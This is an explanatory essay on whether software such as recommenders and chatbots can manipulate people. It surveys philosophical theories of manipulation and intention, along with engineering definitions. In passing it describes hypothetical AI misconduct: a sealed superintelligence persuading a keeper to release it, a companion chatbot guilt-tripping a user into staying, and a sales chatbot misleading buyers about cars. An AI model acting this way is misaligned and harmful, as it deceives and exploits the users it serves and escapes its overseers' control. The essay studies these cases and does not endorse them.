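# Can machines manipulate? The concept of manipulation when the influence comes from a machine

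## What is manipulation, and why do machines make it hard to define?

To manipulate someone is, roughly, to get them to believe, feel or do something without forcing them and without relying on honest reasons. Philosophers have found counterexamples to almost every attempt to make this definition more precise. The practice is ancient, but *An Elusive Concept* (Cohen, 2025) traces the first recorded English use of the word in this sense to 1828 and the first philosophical papers on its meaning to the 1970s. Those papers discussed what one person does to another. More recently, people have begun to say that software, such as a video feed, an advertising system or a chatbot, manipulates its users. Whether that can be literally true depends on what manipulation is, and in particular on whether it requires a mind behind it.

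The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) illustrates the stereotypical case with two people, Irving and Tonya. Irving wants Tonya to do one thing, but she plans to do another. He has tried giving her reasons and failed, and he is unwilling to use force. So he makes her feel guilty about her plan, plays on a fear she already has, sulks, nags, charms her, or gets her to doubt her own judgement until she relies on his. Most people would call any of these manipulation. Irving picks his method to get the result he wants, and Tonya still makes her own choice, though he has distorted it.

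### Persuasion, coercion, deception and nudging

Suppose a man wants his partner to clean the house. He might tell her, truthfully, that the landlord is inspecting tomorrow, and let her weigh it. That is rational persuasion. He might instead take her car keys and keep them until the kitchen is done. That is coercion, because he narrows her options until doing as he wants is the only sensible one. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, observe that persuasion and coercion are very different morally but both happen in the open. The target of either usually knows what is going on.

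In their own version of the example, he lies to her that her mother is coming to visit, and she cleans for what would be an excellent reason if it were true. Susser and his co-authors count this kind of deception as a form of manipulation. Cohen thinks that people can deceive without manipulating and manipulate without deceiving. A grumpy man on a street corner who answers "No clue!" when a stranger asks the way, though he knows it, has deceived the stranger but hardly manipulated him, since he took no interest in how the stranger's mind works. Someone can also manipulate by saying only true things. People queuing for a photocopier let someone go ahead more readily if the request comes with a reason, and according to the research Cohen cites, it works just as well when the reason is "because I have to make some copies".

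A nudge changes the setting in which people choose but leaves all their options in place. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who introduced the term, give the example of a cafeteria that puts the healthier food at eye level. Philosophers disagree about whether nudges manipulate. Susser and colleagues argue that a nutrition label does not, because it helps people think, while the cafeteria layout plausibly does, because it is meant to work without the customer noticing. Some defenders of nudging reply that something has to be at eye level. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counters this with the example of a crowded subway car. Passengers cannot help bumping into one another, but that does not excuse one who deliberately bumps a rival for a job out through the closing doors. The same arguments apply to software, since a video feed also has to put something first.

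### Four theories of human manipulation

Susser and his co-authors define manipulation as hidden influence, in which someone intentionally and covertly influences another person's decisions by exploiting their weaknesses as a decision-maker. "Covertly" means that the person is not aware of the influence and could not easily become aware of it. The standard counterexample is the guilt trip. Jongepier and Klenk (2022) point out in *Online manipulation* that a person can see that someone is trying to make them feel guilty, and still feel guilty and give in. Susser and his co-authors suspect that such cases are mostly failed attempts at concealment, and they hold that manipulation strictly succeeds only when the target remains unaware. This is hard to reconcile with the case of a teenager who openly nags a parent for a new phone until the parent buys it.

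The most popular theory is that manipulation bypasses or subverts the target's reasoning. For example, a surgeon who wants a patient to refuse an operation can say that ten per cent of patients die rather than that ninety per cent survive. The facts are the same, but the wording may decide the patient's choice. But much innocent behaviour also bypasses reasoning, such as smiling at a clerk or dressing well for an interview, so bypassing reason is not enough to make an influence manipulative. It does not seem to be necessary either. Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, imagines James, who will inherit money when his cousin Jacques dies. Jacques believes that life without God would not be worth living. James gives him the best arguments for atheism, and Jacques considers them carefully, is convinced, and kills himself. Jacques reasoned well throughout, and James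 used that reasoning to bring about his death.

The trickery theory holds that a manipulator leads the target into something faulty, such as a false belief, an unfitting emotion or attention to the wrong thing. Iago does all of this to Othello. Noggle (2025), in *Manipulation*, develops this idea into the Mistake Account, on which manipulation is influence that works by introducing a mistake into the target's mental states or processes. Cohen objects to this approach with the story of a shrewd beggar. The beggar follows a family until they enter a shop that sells expensive chocolates, then approaches the father, who has his hand in his pocket and his children watching. The father would have walked past him in the street a minute earlier, but now he gives, acting on values he really holds. Cohen concludes that the beggar manipulated him without leading him into any mistake. A defender of Noggle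 might reply that embarrassment influenced the father more than his values did, though the father could well look back on the gift and approve of it.

The last theory treats manipulation as a form of pressure that falls between persuasion and coercion. For example, a doctor lets a patient see that she will be upset if he does not take his medicine, and he takes it to keep the peace. This theory fits nagging and emotional blackmail, which are hard to explain as hidden influence. It does not fit Iago's trickery, and most philosophers who write about manipulative pressure claim only that some manipulation is of this kind. Noggle's book tries to unite pressure and trickery by arguing that both lead the target into a mistake. He argues that pressure works when people act against their own better judgement, which is itself a mistake, as when they give in to nagging even though they know the relief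 is not worth what they give up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in its 2026 revision, leaves open whether this claim about pressure will convince people.

Cohen concludes that no definition will work, and that cases count as manipulation because they resemble the clearest examples more or less closely. *Manipulation*, by De Marco and Davies, introduces a 2026 exchange in the *Journal of Practical Ethics* in which Noggle and Cohen reply to each other's theories. Anyone who asks whether machines manipulate is therefore applying a concept that is already disputed in the human case.

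### The state of mind and the influence

Whether some of these cases count as manipulation depends on what happens to the target, while others depend on the manipulator's state of mind. Jongepier and Klenk describe a politician who finds that her voters worry about the environment, gives them good arguments for protecting it, and wins office, though she does not care about the environment at all. A colleague could give the same speech and mean every word. The voters would hear the same arguments and reason their way to the same conclusion. If only the insincere politician manipulates them, it must be because of her state of mind, since nothing else differs.

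What makes an act manipulative could be the influence exerted or the mind of whoever exerts it. The theories above mostly draw on both. Susser and his co-authors, for instance, include both "intentionally" and "covertly" in their definition. With human manipulators, the relative importance of these conditions seldom matters, since people who steer others by guilt or fear generally want something from them. Philosophers who require a certain state of mind disagree about which one. Many require an intention, but Michael Klenk requires only a kind of indifference to whether the influence shows the target any good reasons.

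The terms "intentional state" and "intention" are easy to confuse. In philosophy, an intentional state is a state that is about something. The belief that it is raining is about the weather, and the desire for coffee is about coffee. An intention is one kind of intentional state, that of being set on doing something or bringing it about. Something could in principle have intentional states without having intentions. For example, a program that predicts that a certain user will watch a certain video to the end might have something like a belief about that user without being set on doing anything. Showing that a machine has intentional states would therefore not be enough to show that it has intentions.

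### Four machines

The machine that most resembles Irving is an imagined superintelligence, a system far cleverer than any human, which its makers keep sealed off from the world and use only to answer questions. It can act only through words, so it uses no force. It works out from the conversations what its keepers hope for and fear, and eventually talks one of them into letting it out.

A video recommender is a program that picks what to show a user next. Its engineers cannot write down what every user will enjoy, so they choose something they can count, such as the number of seconds a user spends on a video before scrolling on, and set the program up to increase it. In a simple version, the program uses recorded data about the user and each available video to predict watch times, then shows the videos with the highest predictions. A training procedure compares these predictions with the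 real watch times and adjusts the program's internal settings, which may number in the millions, slightly towards values that would have predicted better. The program also occasionally shows videos it has little data on, so that it does not get stuck with its early guesses. After enough rounds, it is very good at finding videos that people keep watching. No step in this loop depends on why a person kept watching, so a minute of delight counts the same as a minute of horrified fascination.

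Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024) gives a hypothetical example of a recommendation algorithm going wrong. An engineer at Instagram builds an algorithm to suggest videos and advertisements that will interest people, measuring interest by watch time and clicks. After some training, the algorithm shows American users of every political leaning far-right videos that call for insurrection, next to advertisements for guns. Users watch and click whether they like the videos or find them repulsive but cannot look away. The engineer had expected the algorithm to match people with things they were already interested in, and did not foresee this result. The example relies on a real gap between what engineers want and what they can measure.

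The advertising algorithm works on the same principle, trying out wordings, layouts, notifications and times of day and keeping whatever raises purchases. Susser and his co-authors describe a psychiatrist whose advertisements go to people who seem depressed, at the hours when their depression is likely to be worst. If the psychiatrist planned that timing, he is a manipulator and the software is his tool. But the software could also find those hours by trial and error, instructed only to bring in more patients, and the psychiatrist might never learn why his campaign did so well.

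The last example is the companion chatbot, a program people talk to as they would to a friend or partner. Suppose a user types that she has to go to bed. The chatbot replies that it will be lonely without her, and she stays for another half hour. If Irving had done this, it would be an ordinary guilt trip, and not a hidden one.

Here, "machine manipulation" means seemingly manipulative influence by a machine, whether or not it is manipulation in the strict sense. In much machine manipulation, the manipulator would be a person who uses the machine as a tool, as a con man uses a forged letter. Susser and colleagues have such a person in mind when they define online manipulation: someone who uses the technology to secretly sway other people's choices. The psychiatrist who plans his timing easily fits this definition, but the Instagram engineer does not. She was not trying to steer anyone towards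 insurrection or guns, and it is not obvious that anybody else was. If there is a manipulator in her story, the best candidate is the algorithm itself.

But if manipulators need minds, an algorithm seems unlikely to be one. Whether any of the four machines has intentional states is unsettled. The superintelligence looks as though it has a plan, the recommender looks like a device for predicting numbers, and the chatbot writes about loneliness it may not feel. The puzzle is that three claims each look plausible but cannot all be true: manipulation requires an intention, these machines have no intentions, and these machines manipulate people.

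Jessica Pepp, Rachel Sterken, Matthew McKeever and Eliot Michaelson set out three ways to respond in their 2022 chapter "Manipulative machines". The first is to hold that the existing concept of manipulation covers the machines, either because they have the states of mind it requires or because it requires none. The second is to treat the claim that the machines manipulate people as a useful way of speaking that is not strictly true. The third is to ask what purposes a concept of manipulation ought to serve and redesign it accordingly, which philosophers call ameliorative analysis.

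## Does the ordinary concept of manipulation require an intention?

Whether the ordinary concept of manipulation covers machines depends on what state of mind it requires of a manipulator. In 2014, the philosopher Marcia Baron proposed a *mens rea* condition for manipulation, borrowing the term from criminal law. *Mens rea*, Latin for "guilty mind", is the state of mind that makes an act a crime. For example, someone who walks off with a stranger's umbrella is a thief only if he knows it isn't his. Under Baron's condition, a manipulator intends to get another person to do something and has too little concern for her as an agent, someone who makes up her own mind. Baron describes this state of mind as "a combination of intent and recklessness" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

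On this view, a manipulator need not want to lead anyone astray. Irving wants Tonya to change her plan, and he tries guilt or fear because they might work, without caring how they affect her judgement. That is enough to make him a manipulator. Baron adds that a manipulator may not even be aware of his intention.

### An odd apology

Baron argues that it sounds wrong to apologize to a friend for manipulating her by saying, "I didn't mean to; I didn't realize I was manipulating you". Jongepier and Klenk report her explanation, which is that the apology treats manipulation as something a person could do unintentionally. Manipulating seems to be like lying in this respect, since "I'm sorry I lied to you, I didn't mean to" sounds just as strange, whereas "I'm sorry I hurt you, I didn't mean to" is ordinary.

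But the speaker in Baron's example denies two things, that he meant to manipulate his friend and that he realised he was doing it. Baron allows that a manipulator may be unaware of his own intention, so she cannot think he has to realise what he is doing. Much of the oddness also disappears if the speaker has had time to learn about himself. Years later, a man might say to his sister, "I see now that I was manipulating you. I thought I was just worried about you." That is a sensible apology. It would be much stranger to say "I'm sorry I manipulated you, I had no idea you could hear me". So the example gives some support to the claim that a manipulator must be trying to influence someone, but very little to the claim that he must know he is manipulating.

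Baron's example is also about people. Apologising means accepting blame, and Baron's speaker accepts blame and immediately rejects it. This might be why the example sounds odd, whatever "manipulate" means. A video app cannot apologise on its own behalf, so the same test does not apply to it. The closest equivalent is a user's complaint, such as "That app manipulated me into staying up until three, and I don't think anyone meant it to". Most people would easily understand her, but a defender of Baron could reply that they would also understand "my car hates cold mornings", even though a car cannot hate anything.

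### How much intention?

Philosophers who think that manipulation requires an intention disagree about how strong the requirement is. On the weakest version, which Jongepier and Klenk call the general intentionality requirement, a manipulator need only be able to form intentions and act on them. In its favour, they point out that typical manipulators all have this ability, and that people blame (or occasionally praise) manipulators, which seems to make sense only if manipulators can have intentions. If the requirement is correct, a machine that cannot form intentions can strengthen a human manipulator's influence, as real-time profiling does for an advertiser, but it cannot itself be a manipulator.

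The point about blame is weaker than it looks. If machines without intentions can manipulate people, then a manipulator doesn't always deserve blame. Ruling this out from the start assumes that manipulation requires an intention.

Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, defends a much stronger requirement. He pictures a person's beliefs, desires and emotions as levers that have ideal settings. Her beliefs should be true, and she should attend to the ones relevant to her situation. Her desires should match what she thinks she has most reason to do. Her emotions should fit the facts and draw her attention to what matters. On Noggle's account, someone acts manipulatively when he tries to move another person's levers away from the settings he himself considers ideal for her.

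Whether someone manipulates another person therefore depends on the direction in which he means to push that person, not on the method he uses. According to a well-known story, the psychologist B. F. Skinner's students agreed to pay attention to him only when he stepped towards the door, and before long he was lecturing from the hallway. A therapist may also use conditioning, but to bring a patient's desires into line with the patient's own view of what there is reason to do. Noggle counts what the students did as manipulation, but not what the therapist does.

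Noggle gives two reasons for defining manipulation by the manipulator's own beliefs and aims. First, lying works the same way, since a man who says something he believes to be false is lying even if it turns out to be true. Second, there would be little point in telling people not to manipulate if they could not tell when they were doing it. He accepts some uncomfortable consequences of this definition. A sincere racist who stirs up fear of another race does not manipulate his listeners, because he thinks their fear would be appropriate. Neither does an advertiser who believes his own advertisements, or a child who sulks because she honestly thinks her wishes matter more than everyone else's. Noggle points out that these people may still be doing something wrong, and that the sincere racist may be worse than one who is only pretending.

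According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, it would be counterintuitive for a theory to imply that manipulation is impossible for children, or for people with personality disorders who manipulate others out of habit. Under Noggle's theory, a child who knows she is demanding more than her share can still manipulate her parents. But the theory also implies that many children whose parents would call them manipulative are not manipulating anyone.

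A different objection, from Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation*, is that manipulators usually just want a result and have no views about ideal settings. In one case, Mark, a terrible cook, tells his wife Carola that he will hurt himself unless she eats the lunch he has made. In another, a politician makes sexist remarks because he expects his opponents' angry reaction to put off undecided voters. Anger is a reasonable response to sexism, so he is not trying to give his opponents an inappropriate emotion. In a third, a school cafeteria manager nudges students towards healthy food because he wants them to eat better, and he accepts as a side effect that they may do so without thinking. Klenk concludes that Noggle mistakes something manipulators tolerate for their aim.

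Noggle's paper contains an example that answers the case of Mark. Hansel and Gretel take turns choosing a restaurant, and when it is Gretel's turn, Hansel sulks so that she will give his preference more weight than it deserves. Mark could be doing the same thing with lunch. The politician is harder to explain this way. The cafeteria manager probably thinks that he is moving the students towards what is best for them, in which case Noggle's 1996 theory implies that he is not manipulating them. Readers who are sure that he is manipulating them will count this against the theory, but the dispute about nudges shows that many people are not sure.

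Moti Gorin also requires a particular kind of intention, but one about the manipulator's own conduct. The Stanford Encyclopedia quotes his view that manipulation is influence that "deliberately fails to track reasons". This suits his example of James, who gives his cousin excellent arguments for atheism in order to inherit his money. Their quality is not why James uses them, and he would presumably have used bad arguments if they had worked better. A video recommender trained only on watch time also fails to track reasons, but it does not seem to do so deliberately.

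### Joan and Neal

Kate Manne argues that manipulation does not require a conscious intention. In a chapter published in 2014, she describes Joan, who showers expensive presents on relatives she thinks neglect her. Joan does not consciously intend to make them feel guilty, but as Manne tells the story, it is plausible that the gifts are an attempt to do so and that Joan is behaving manipulatively. In a more extreme example, Neal manipulates despite trying not to. Someone who thinks that manipulation must be conscious can deny that either of them manipulates anybody, but that is hard to believe in Joan's case, because her relatives would surely recognise what she was doing and might do so before she did.

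These cases should still be read as involving an intention. In *On Leaving Well Enough Alone*, an earlier paper for a 2012 workshop, Manne says that manipulative behaviour has to be intentional, and calls this "a fairly innocuous assumption". She adds that people can do something intentionally without doing it entirely deliberately or being open with themselves about it. Her main example is the heroine of the film *Amélie*, who secretly arranges other people's happiness and even convinces a widow that the husband who left her had wanted to come back. Amélie means well and gains nothing. So for Manne, manipulation requires an intention, but the intention can be kind and can be hidden from the person who has it.

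Joan's case still matters for the question about machines because she cannot report her own intention, so others would have to infer it from her behaviour. If her most lavish gifts always went to the relatives who had neglected her most, and stopped when those relatives began to call, that would be good evidence of a motive she had not admitted to herself. But an advertising algorithm may produce a similar pattern, sending more messages to people who are losing interest and stopping when they return. If manipulation does not require a conscious plan, and the evidence for an unconscious one lies in behaviour, it is no longer obvious what distinguishes Joan from the algorithm. One answer is that Joan wants her relatives' attention, whereas the algorithm wants nothing, but examining the concept of manipulation cannot settle whether that is true of every machine.

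### What does a machine owe its users?

Even if a machine intended to get its users to do something, it would meet only half of Baron's condition, which also requires insufficient concern for them as agents. Concern is insufficient when it is less than someone ought to have. A doctor who brushes aside a patient's questions, for example, has less concern for her than he owes her. A thermostat has no concern for the people in the room, but its concern isn't insufficient, because it doesn't owe them any. The same is true of a recommender if it owes its users nothing.

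The account would seem to include too much if we repaired it by dropping the comparison and requiring only that the manipulator has no concern for the other person. Suppose a health service sets up a chatbot to persuade people to get vaccinated by answering their questions accurately and at whatever length they like. Even if the chatbot intends to persuade them and cares about none of them, it is hard to see what they could object to. Philosophers who say that the insincere environmental politician manipulates her voters might say the same about this chatbot, but the politician wants office for herself, while the chatbot is not using anyone to get something it wants.

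Someone might also object that a thing can be insufficient without owing anyone anything. A car's brakes are insufficient if they are weaker than drivers need. Similarly, a company that sells a chatbot as a friend invites people to expect concern from the chatbot, and they could call it inadequate when it shows none. But weak brakes are a defect in the car, and it would be unreasonable to accuse them of recklessness. Baron is describing a way in which one agent wrongs another. To apply her condition to the chatbot, one would have to either show that the chatbot itself has duties or give up the idea that a manipulator's lack of concern is a moral failing.

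The missing concern is easier to find in the people who build the machine. The Stanford Encyclopedia mentions that an algorithm might be manipulative because its designer took too little care to keep it from influencing people manipulatively. The engineer at Instagram might fit this description. She wanted people to watch and click, and perhaps she was reckless about how the algorithm would get them to, which comes close to Baron's combination of intent and recklessness. If she was reckless, she manipulated people into watching. She did not manipulate them into sympathy for an insurrection, since she never wanted that, and the algorithm is still not a manipulator in its own right.

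### Is there one concept to find?

Baron, Noggle, Klenk and Manne all rely on the same method. A philosopher proposes conditions for manipulation, someone describes a case, and readers compare what the conditions imply with what they would say. Jongepier and Klenk list several reasons to doubt that this works. The method assumes that concepts can be defined in terms of simpler concepts, which may be false of concepts in general. It also appeals to what "we" would say, and "we" may be philosophers from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies, whose intuitions other people might not share.

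Machines raise a further difficulty. Human manipulators nearly always want something from their targets, so we can't tell from familiar cases whether manipulation requires an intention or just usually comes with one. Someone who had only ever seen people kill each other on purpose, and had learned one word for it, might not know whether the word meant "murder" or just "kill", and so whether it applied to a falling rock that killed a climber. English speakers could be in the same position with "manipulate".

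Some philosophers think the search for necessary and sufficient conditions is hopeless. Felicia Ackerman argued in 1995 that many features count towards calling something manipulation, among them deceptiveness, pressure and shrewdness, but that none is necessary or sufficient. This is close to Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea of family resemblance, on which the things that fall under a concept can be alike in overlapping ways without all sharing any one feature. Shlomo Cohen's theory is the most detailed of this kind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, his list of relevant features includes getting into the target's head, exploiting her psychological weaknesses, working in ways that are not transparent to her, having effects she does not want, and departing from what people would expect in the situation. The list also includes an intention to influence her "in a mechanifying way", as if operating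 a device, but only as one feature among others.

On a view like Cohen's, a recommender with no intentions could still manipulate people to some degree. Suppose it keeps a tired teenager watching until three in the morning. It exploits a weakness of hers, she cannot see how it works, and she regrets the result. This is less like the clearest cases of manipulation than what Irving does to Tonya, but much more like them than a nutrition label is. However, the view sets no threshold for how much resemblance is enough. Jongepier and Klenk reply with a comparison adapted from the philosopher Sophie Grace Chappell. Mountains have no exact definition, and the category fades out into hills, but geologists study them regardless. This is a fair reply when only a few odd cases are in doubt. With machines, the doubtful cases are a large and growing class, and people want to know whether to include them.

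Jessica Pepp and her co-authors raise a more basic doubt about whether speakers share a single concept of manipulation. The article for Cardiff University that presents their ideas considers the possibility that "we don't really know what we mean" when we say that machines manipulate us, but sets it aside and expresses optimism about revising the definition. There are other signs of a divided concept, though. The philosopher Anne Barnhill thinks that ordinary usage is inconsistent about whether a manipulator has to make the target's beliefs and emotions actually worse, or only worse by the manipulator's own standards. Even Noggle tells readers who do not share his intuitions that they can treat "manipulation" as a technical term, or take his theory as a recommendation about how to use the word.

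Manipulating and being manipulated may need separate accounts, as Klenk argues in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*. He imagines a version of *Othello* in which Iago turns out to be a cyborg, and claims that whatever is wrong with Othello's jealous beliefs would be just as wrong in that version. If so, people who say that manipulation requires an intention may be thinking about Iago, and people who say that machines manipulate us may be thinking about Othello. The two ideas are hard to separate completely, because it sounds odd to say that Othello was manipulated but nothing manipulated him. Still, Allen Wood accepts that there can be manipulation without a manipulator.

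### What do ordinary speakers say?

Philosophers' intuitions about manipulation may be unrepresentative. Jongepier and Klenk think that experiments could help by collecting a wider range of intuitions, but they caution that if manipulation is a technical concept that takes some expertise to apply, a survey of laypeople may reveal little about it.

Experiments on lying offer a comparison. In *Can a Robot Lie?* (2021), Markus Kneer tested whether people judge a robot that deceives someone with words as they would judge a human. Participants were willing to say that the robot intended to deceive. They called its statement a lie as readily as the human's, and they blamed the robot to a similar extent.

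How much this shows about manipulation depends partly on how the two concepts are related, which philosophers dispute. Cohen (2023), in *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?*, warns that people who debate the ethics of manipulation and deception risk arguing past each other because they mean different things by both words. In Noggle's 1996 theory, every lie is an act of manipulation, so anyone who thinks that a robot can lie should also think that it can manipulate. But lying requires an assertion, so this inference applies to a companion chatbot or the imagined superintelligence, and not to a recommender that only puts one video after another. And when the chatbot says that it will be lonely without the user, she may give in out of guilt, whether or not she believes it.

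Kneer's results also do not show that people use a concept that requires no intention, because his participants said the robot meant to deceive. They may have thought that lying requires an intention and that the robot had one, or they may have been speaking loosely about both the lie and the intention. A better test for manipulation would keep the influence the same and change only its history. Some participants would read that a chatbot had worked out that its user was lonely and planned to make her feel guilty. Others would read that the chatbot used the same words only because, in earlier trials, users who saw them had stayed longer. If both groups called it manipulation, but only the first group said the chatbot had intended anything, that would be good evidence that the ordinary concept does not require an intention.

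## Do machines have the intentions that manipulation might require?

If some machines have intentions, they could manipulate people in the ordinary sense of the word, even if Baron is right that a manipulator must intend to get someone to do something. Most of the recent debate concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots. These programs learn from large amounts of text to continue a text one word or part of a word at a time. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, trace the disputes about them to deeper disagreements about what language and thought are, so better chatbots alone are unlikely to end the disputes.

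### From answers to intentions

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) give a short argument that chatbots have intentions. ChatGPT observably gives the right answer when someone asks it for the capital of France. They argue that answering is a speech act, that speech acts are actions, and that anything that acts has intentions, which set the goal of what it does. So ChatGPT has intentions. By similar steps they argue that it has beliefs, knowledge and reasoning, and they conclude that it is "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent". They leave consciousness aside. Their argument requires only that an action be strong evidence of an intention, not that action by its very nature require one.

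Sceptics often reply that a language model is just autocomplete. Cappelen and Dever answer that a van Gogh is plant pigment suspended in oil, but nobody thinks it is just that. A more careful sceptic says that text prediction fully explains what a chatbot does. Cappelen and Dever think this begs the question, because it leaves understanding and answering out of what has to be explained. But the sceptic can reply that she is explaining why the chatbot *seems* to understand. Someone who explains how a conjuror made a coin vanish removes the reason for believing in magic without assuming that there is none. Cappelen and Dever have a stronger argument when they add that nobody yet knows how to explain a chatbot so completely.

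Their starting observation is less secure than it looks. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes research finding that people see goals and intentions even in simple moving shapes. It warns against treating behaviour that looks intentional as evidence of real intentionality. This is too strict as a general rule, since behaviour is most of the evidence anyone has about other people's intentions, but the warning is a good reason to want more than a first impression.

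Strangely, the method would also let a user infer that a chatbot had an intention from the observation that it manipulated her, since manipulating someone is an action and actions require intentions. Someone who is sure that chatbots have no intentions could use the same reasoning to conclude that she was mistaken about being manipulated. *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* makes a similar argument about speech. It argues that words need certain intentions behind them to have literal meaning, and that language models cannot plausibly have the right kinds. On this view, "I'll be lonely without you" has no literal meaning when a chatbot produces it, though a user who reads it may still stay up because of it.

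Even if Cappelen and Dever are right that a chatbot intends to answer questions, it does not follow that it intends to keep someone from going to bed. Their argument shows at most that a chatbot could have such an intention. It does not apply to the video recommender, which does not answer questions.

### The best explanation of behaviour

Interpretationists hold that to have beliefs and desires is to behave in a way that makes sense in light of them. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes Daniel Dennett's claim that a system whose behaviour we can predict well by attributing beliefs and desires to it is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman defended a version of this view for language models in 2025. In a comment on pauldfr's Substack newsletter, Goldstein compares beliefs to tectonic plates, which on his view exist if and only if geology's best theory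 includes them. The theory should include them only if they help to explain what geologists find. Psychology has to explain behaviour, so if the best theory of a chatbot's behaviour includes desires, then the chatbot has desires, whether or not anyone can find a separate structure for each of them inside it. Goldstein and Lederman therefore regard any such desires as real, as tectonic plates are, and so go further than those who treat machines as if they had minds because it helps prediction.

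Interpretationism fits some programs well. *AI Wellbeing* discusses a simulated character, run by a language model, who plans a Valentine's Day party. An observer who knew only that she wanted the party to go well could predict that she would invite guests, without reading the code.

On this view, a system has desires only if they provide the best available explanation of its behavior, so the view doesn't give desires to almost everything, including thermostats. The simple recommender shows whichever video has the highest predicted watch time, and we can predict everything it does from that rule alone. If we add that it wants a teenager to stay up, we will expect it to use tricks that it never uses.

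The companion chatbot is a harder case. Suppose the user replies that guilt makes her want to delete the app. If the chatbot stops appealing to guilt and starts a story with a cliffhanger, then opens with a story the next night, "it wants her to stay" explains the change of tactics. If it keeps telling her how lonely it will be, it is probably repeating a familiar pattern. On this view, there may be no single answer for all chatbots, and people would have to test each one. The test will not always be decisive, because "it wants to please her" and "it wants to keep her here" predict the same replies on many evenings.

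It is also unclear what has the desire. Goldstein and Lederman attribute beliefs and desires to each separate conversation, not to the underlying model. The philosopher David Chalmers takes a related view in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*. In this view, people talk to "quasi-agents" that each belong to a particular conversation thread. If either view is right, a companion app with a million users may contain a million manipulators, each targeting one user.

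### Playing a part

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, think it is a mistake to speak literally of a chatbot's beliefs or intentions. A chatbot's developers place a hidden script before each conversation, describing a friendly and knowledgeable assistant, and the model continues the script as such a character plausibly would. If the conversation starts to resemble a love story, the model may play a rejected lover, because its training text contains many of them. They compare the model to an actor in improvised theatre, but call it "role-play all the way down" because there is no performer with aims of his own behind the part.

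They support this with the game of twenty questions. A user asks the chatbot to think of an object and tries to guess what it is. When she gives up, the chatbot names something that fits all its answers, say a teapot. But if she has it regenerate that reply, it may name a kettle. A person who had thought of a teapot at the start would name the teapot again. A user could run the same test on the chatbot that says it will be lonely. If on a second try it wishes her goodnight, it probably had no settled plan to keep her from leaving.

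Shanahan and his co-authors admit that a hidden note would change the result of the game, since the chatbot could write down "teapot" at the start. Many newer models write out their reasoning before they reply. If a chatbot writes in its notes that the user is about to leave and that guilt might hold her, and its next ten replies follow from those notes, the test no longer counts against its having an intention. The paper is also about models before reinforcement learning, a further stage of training that makes a model's highly rated replies more likely. Shanahan and his co-authors say it is unclear how well their comparison holds after this stage, which commercial chatbots usually go through.

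Shanahan and his co-authors think role play can do harm. One of their examples is a chatbot instructed to sell cars for more than they are worth. It misleads one buyer about the car's age and another about its mileage, depending on what each does not know. They would say that the chatbot is playing a dishonest dealer. But if an actor left the theatre and kept playing a con man until a stranger gave him her savings, he would have conned her. Shanahan could answer that the actor wants the money and the model wants nothing. This is a good reply if the supposed manipulator is the model, which plays countless characters with conflicting aims, but it is less persuasive if the supposed manipulator is the character in a single conversation, who pursues the sale from the first message to the last.

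### Sampling and choosing

*Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (Keshet, 2026) gives the flattest denial that machines have intentions. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and a random draw picks one. The same question can therefore get different answers, which may look like choice, but Keshet points out that a random draw doesn't make the model the author of its answer. He adds that a model's states are not about anything for the model itself. A thermometer's reading of 22°C is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way. If the reading is wrong, the thermometer is faulty but not mistaken, whereas a person who wrongly thinks there is a dog in the yard is mistaken. Keshet considers language models to be like the thermometer in this respect. He says the same of models that write out their reasoning, because they select among possible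 answers by likelihood or by a score without recognising anything as a reason.

Keshet's main conclusion is that language models are not morally responsible for what they do, because responsibility requires a being that can take its actions as its own and answer for them. Intention seems to require less. A three-year-old who whines for sweets intends to get them, though nobody would hold her fully responsible for her methods. So language models could lack responsibility and still have intentions. The claim that their states mean nothing to them more directly challenges the idea that they have intentions, because an intention has to be about something. An interpretationist will reply that what a state is about depends on its part in the best explanation of behaviour, so the two sides disagree about what makes a state about something.

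Keshet's account of training also leaves out reinforcement learning. He describes a model that learns to predict the next word of human text and only afterwards produces text of its own. But if a company trained a companion chatbot by rewarding it for long conversations, the effects of its replies on users would shape what it wrote later. The comparison with a thermometer would then be less apt, though this would not prove that the chatbot had intentions.

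Looking inside the model will not settle the dispute by itself. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* sets out conditions for an internal pattern to count as a belief: it should usually be true, fit with the system's other beliefs, turn up across different subjects and help guide what the system does. If researchers found a pattern inside a chatbot that becomes active whenever a user seems lonely, they would still need to find out whether it changes what the chatbot writes to that user.

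### A definition for engineers

Engineers need a way to tell whether a program is manipulating its users even while philosophers disagree about minds. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes manipulation by AI along four axes that someone could in principle measure. Incentive is whether influencing people would earn the system more reward in training. Intent is whether the system reliably acts on that incentive as part of something like a plan. Covertness is how unaware people are of the way the system is trying to change them, and harm is whether the influence leaves them worse off. The paper does not combine the four into a single definition.

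Harm and covertness also raise difficulties. To say that a recommender harmed someone's political views, we have to decide what her views would have been without it and whether those would have been better. Carroll and colleagues also suggest that people who know about an influence and do not agree to it are coerced, not manipulated. This is hard to accept for the companion chatbot, because the user can see that its messages appeal to her guilt but is not coerced, since she is free to close the app.

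By their definition, a system has intent if it "can be understood as engaging in a reasoning or planning process" about how its behaviour affects some objective. They say they are making no claim about whether machines have minds or moral status, and that designers remain responsible for what they build.

### When does it pay to change the user?

Carroll and colleagues explain incentives with causal influence diagrams. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) used these diagrams to work out what a system has an incentive to observe or control. The arrows show what affects what, and the points they connect stand for the system's decisions, facts about the world, or whatever the training rewards.

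Suppose a recommender shows a user one video on each of two evenings and is rewarded for the total minutes she watches. Arrows run from the first video to the minutes she watches that evening and to her tastes on the second evening, since what she watches may change what she likes. Arrows also run from those tastes and from the second video to the minutes she watches on the second evening.

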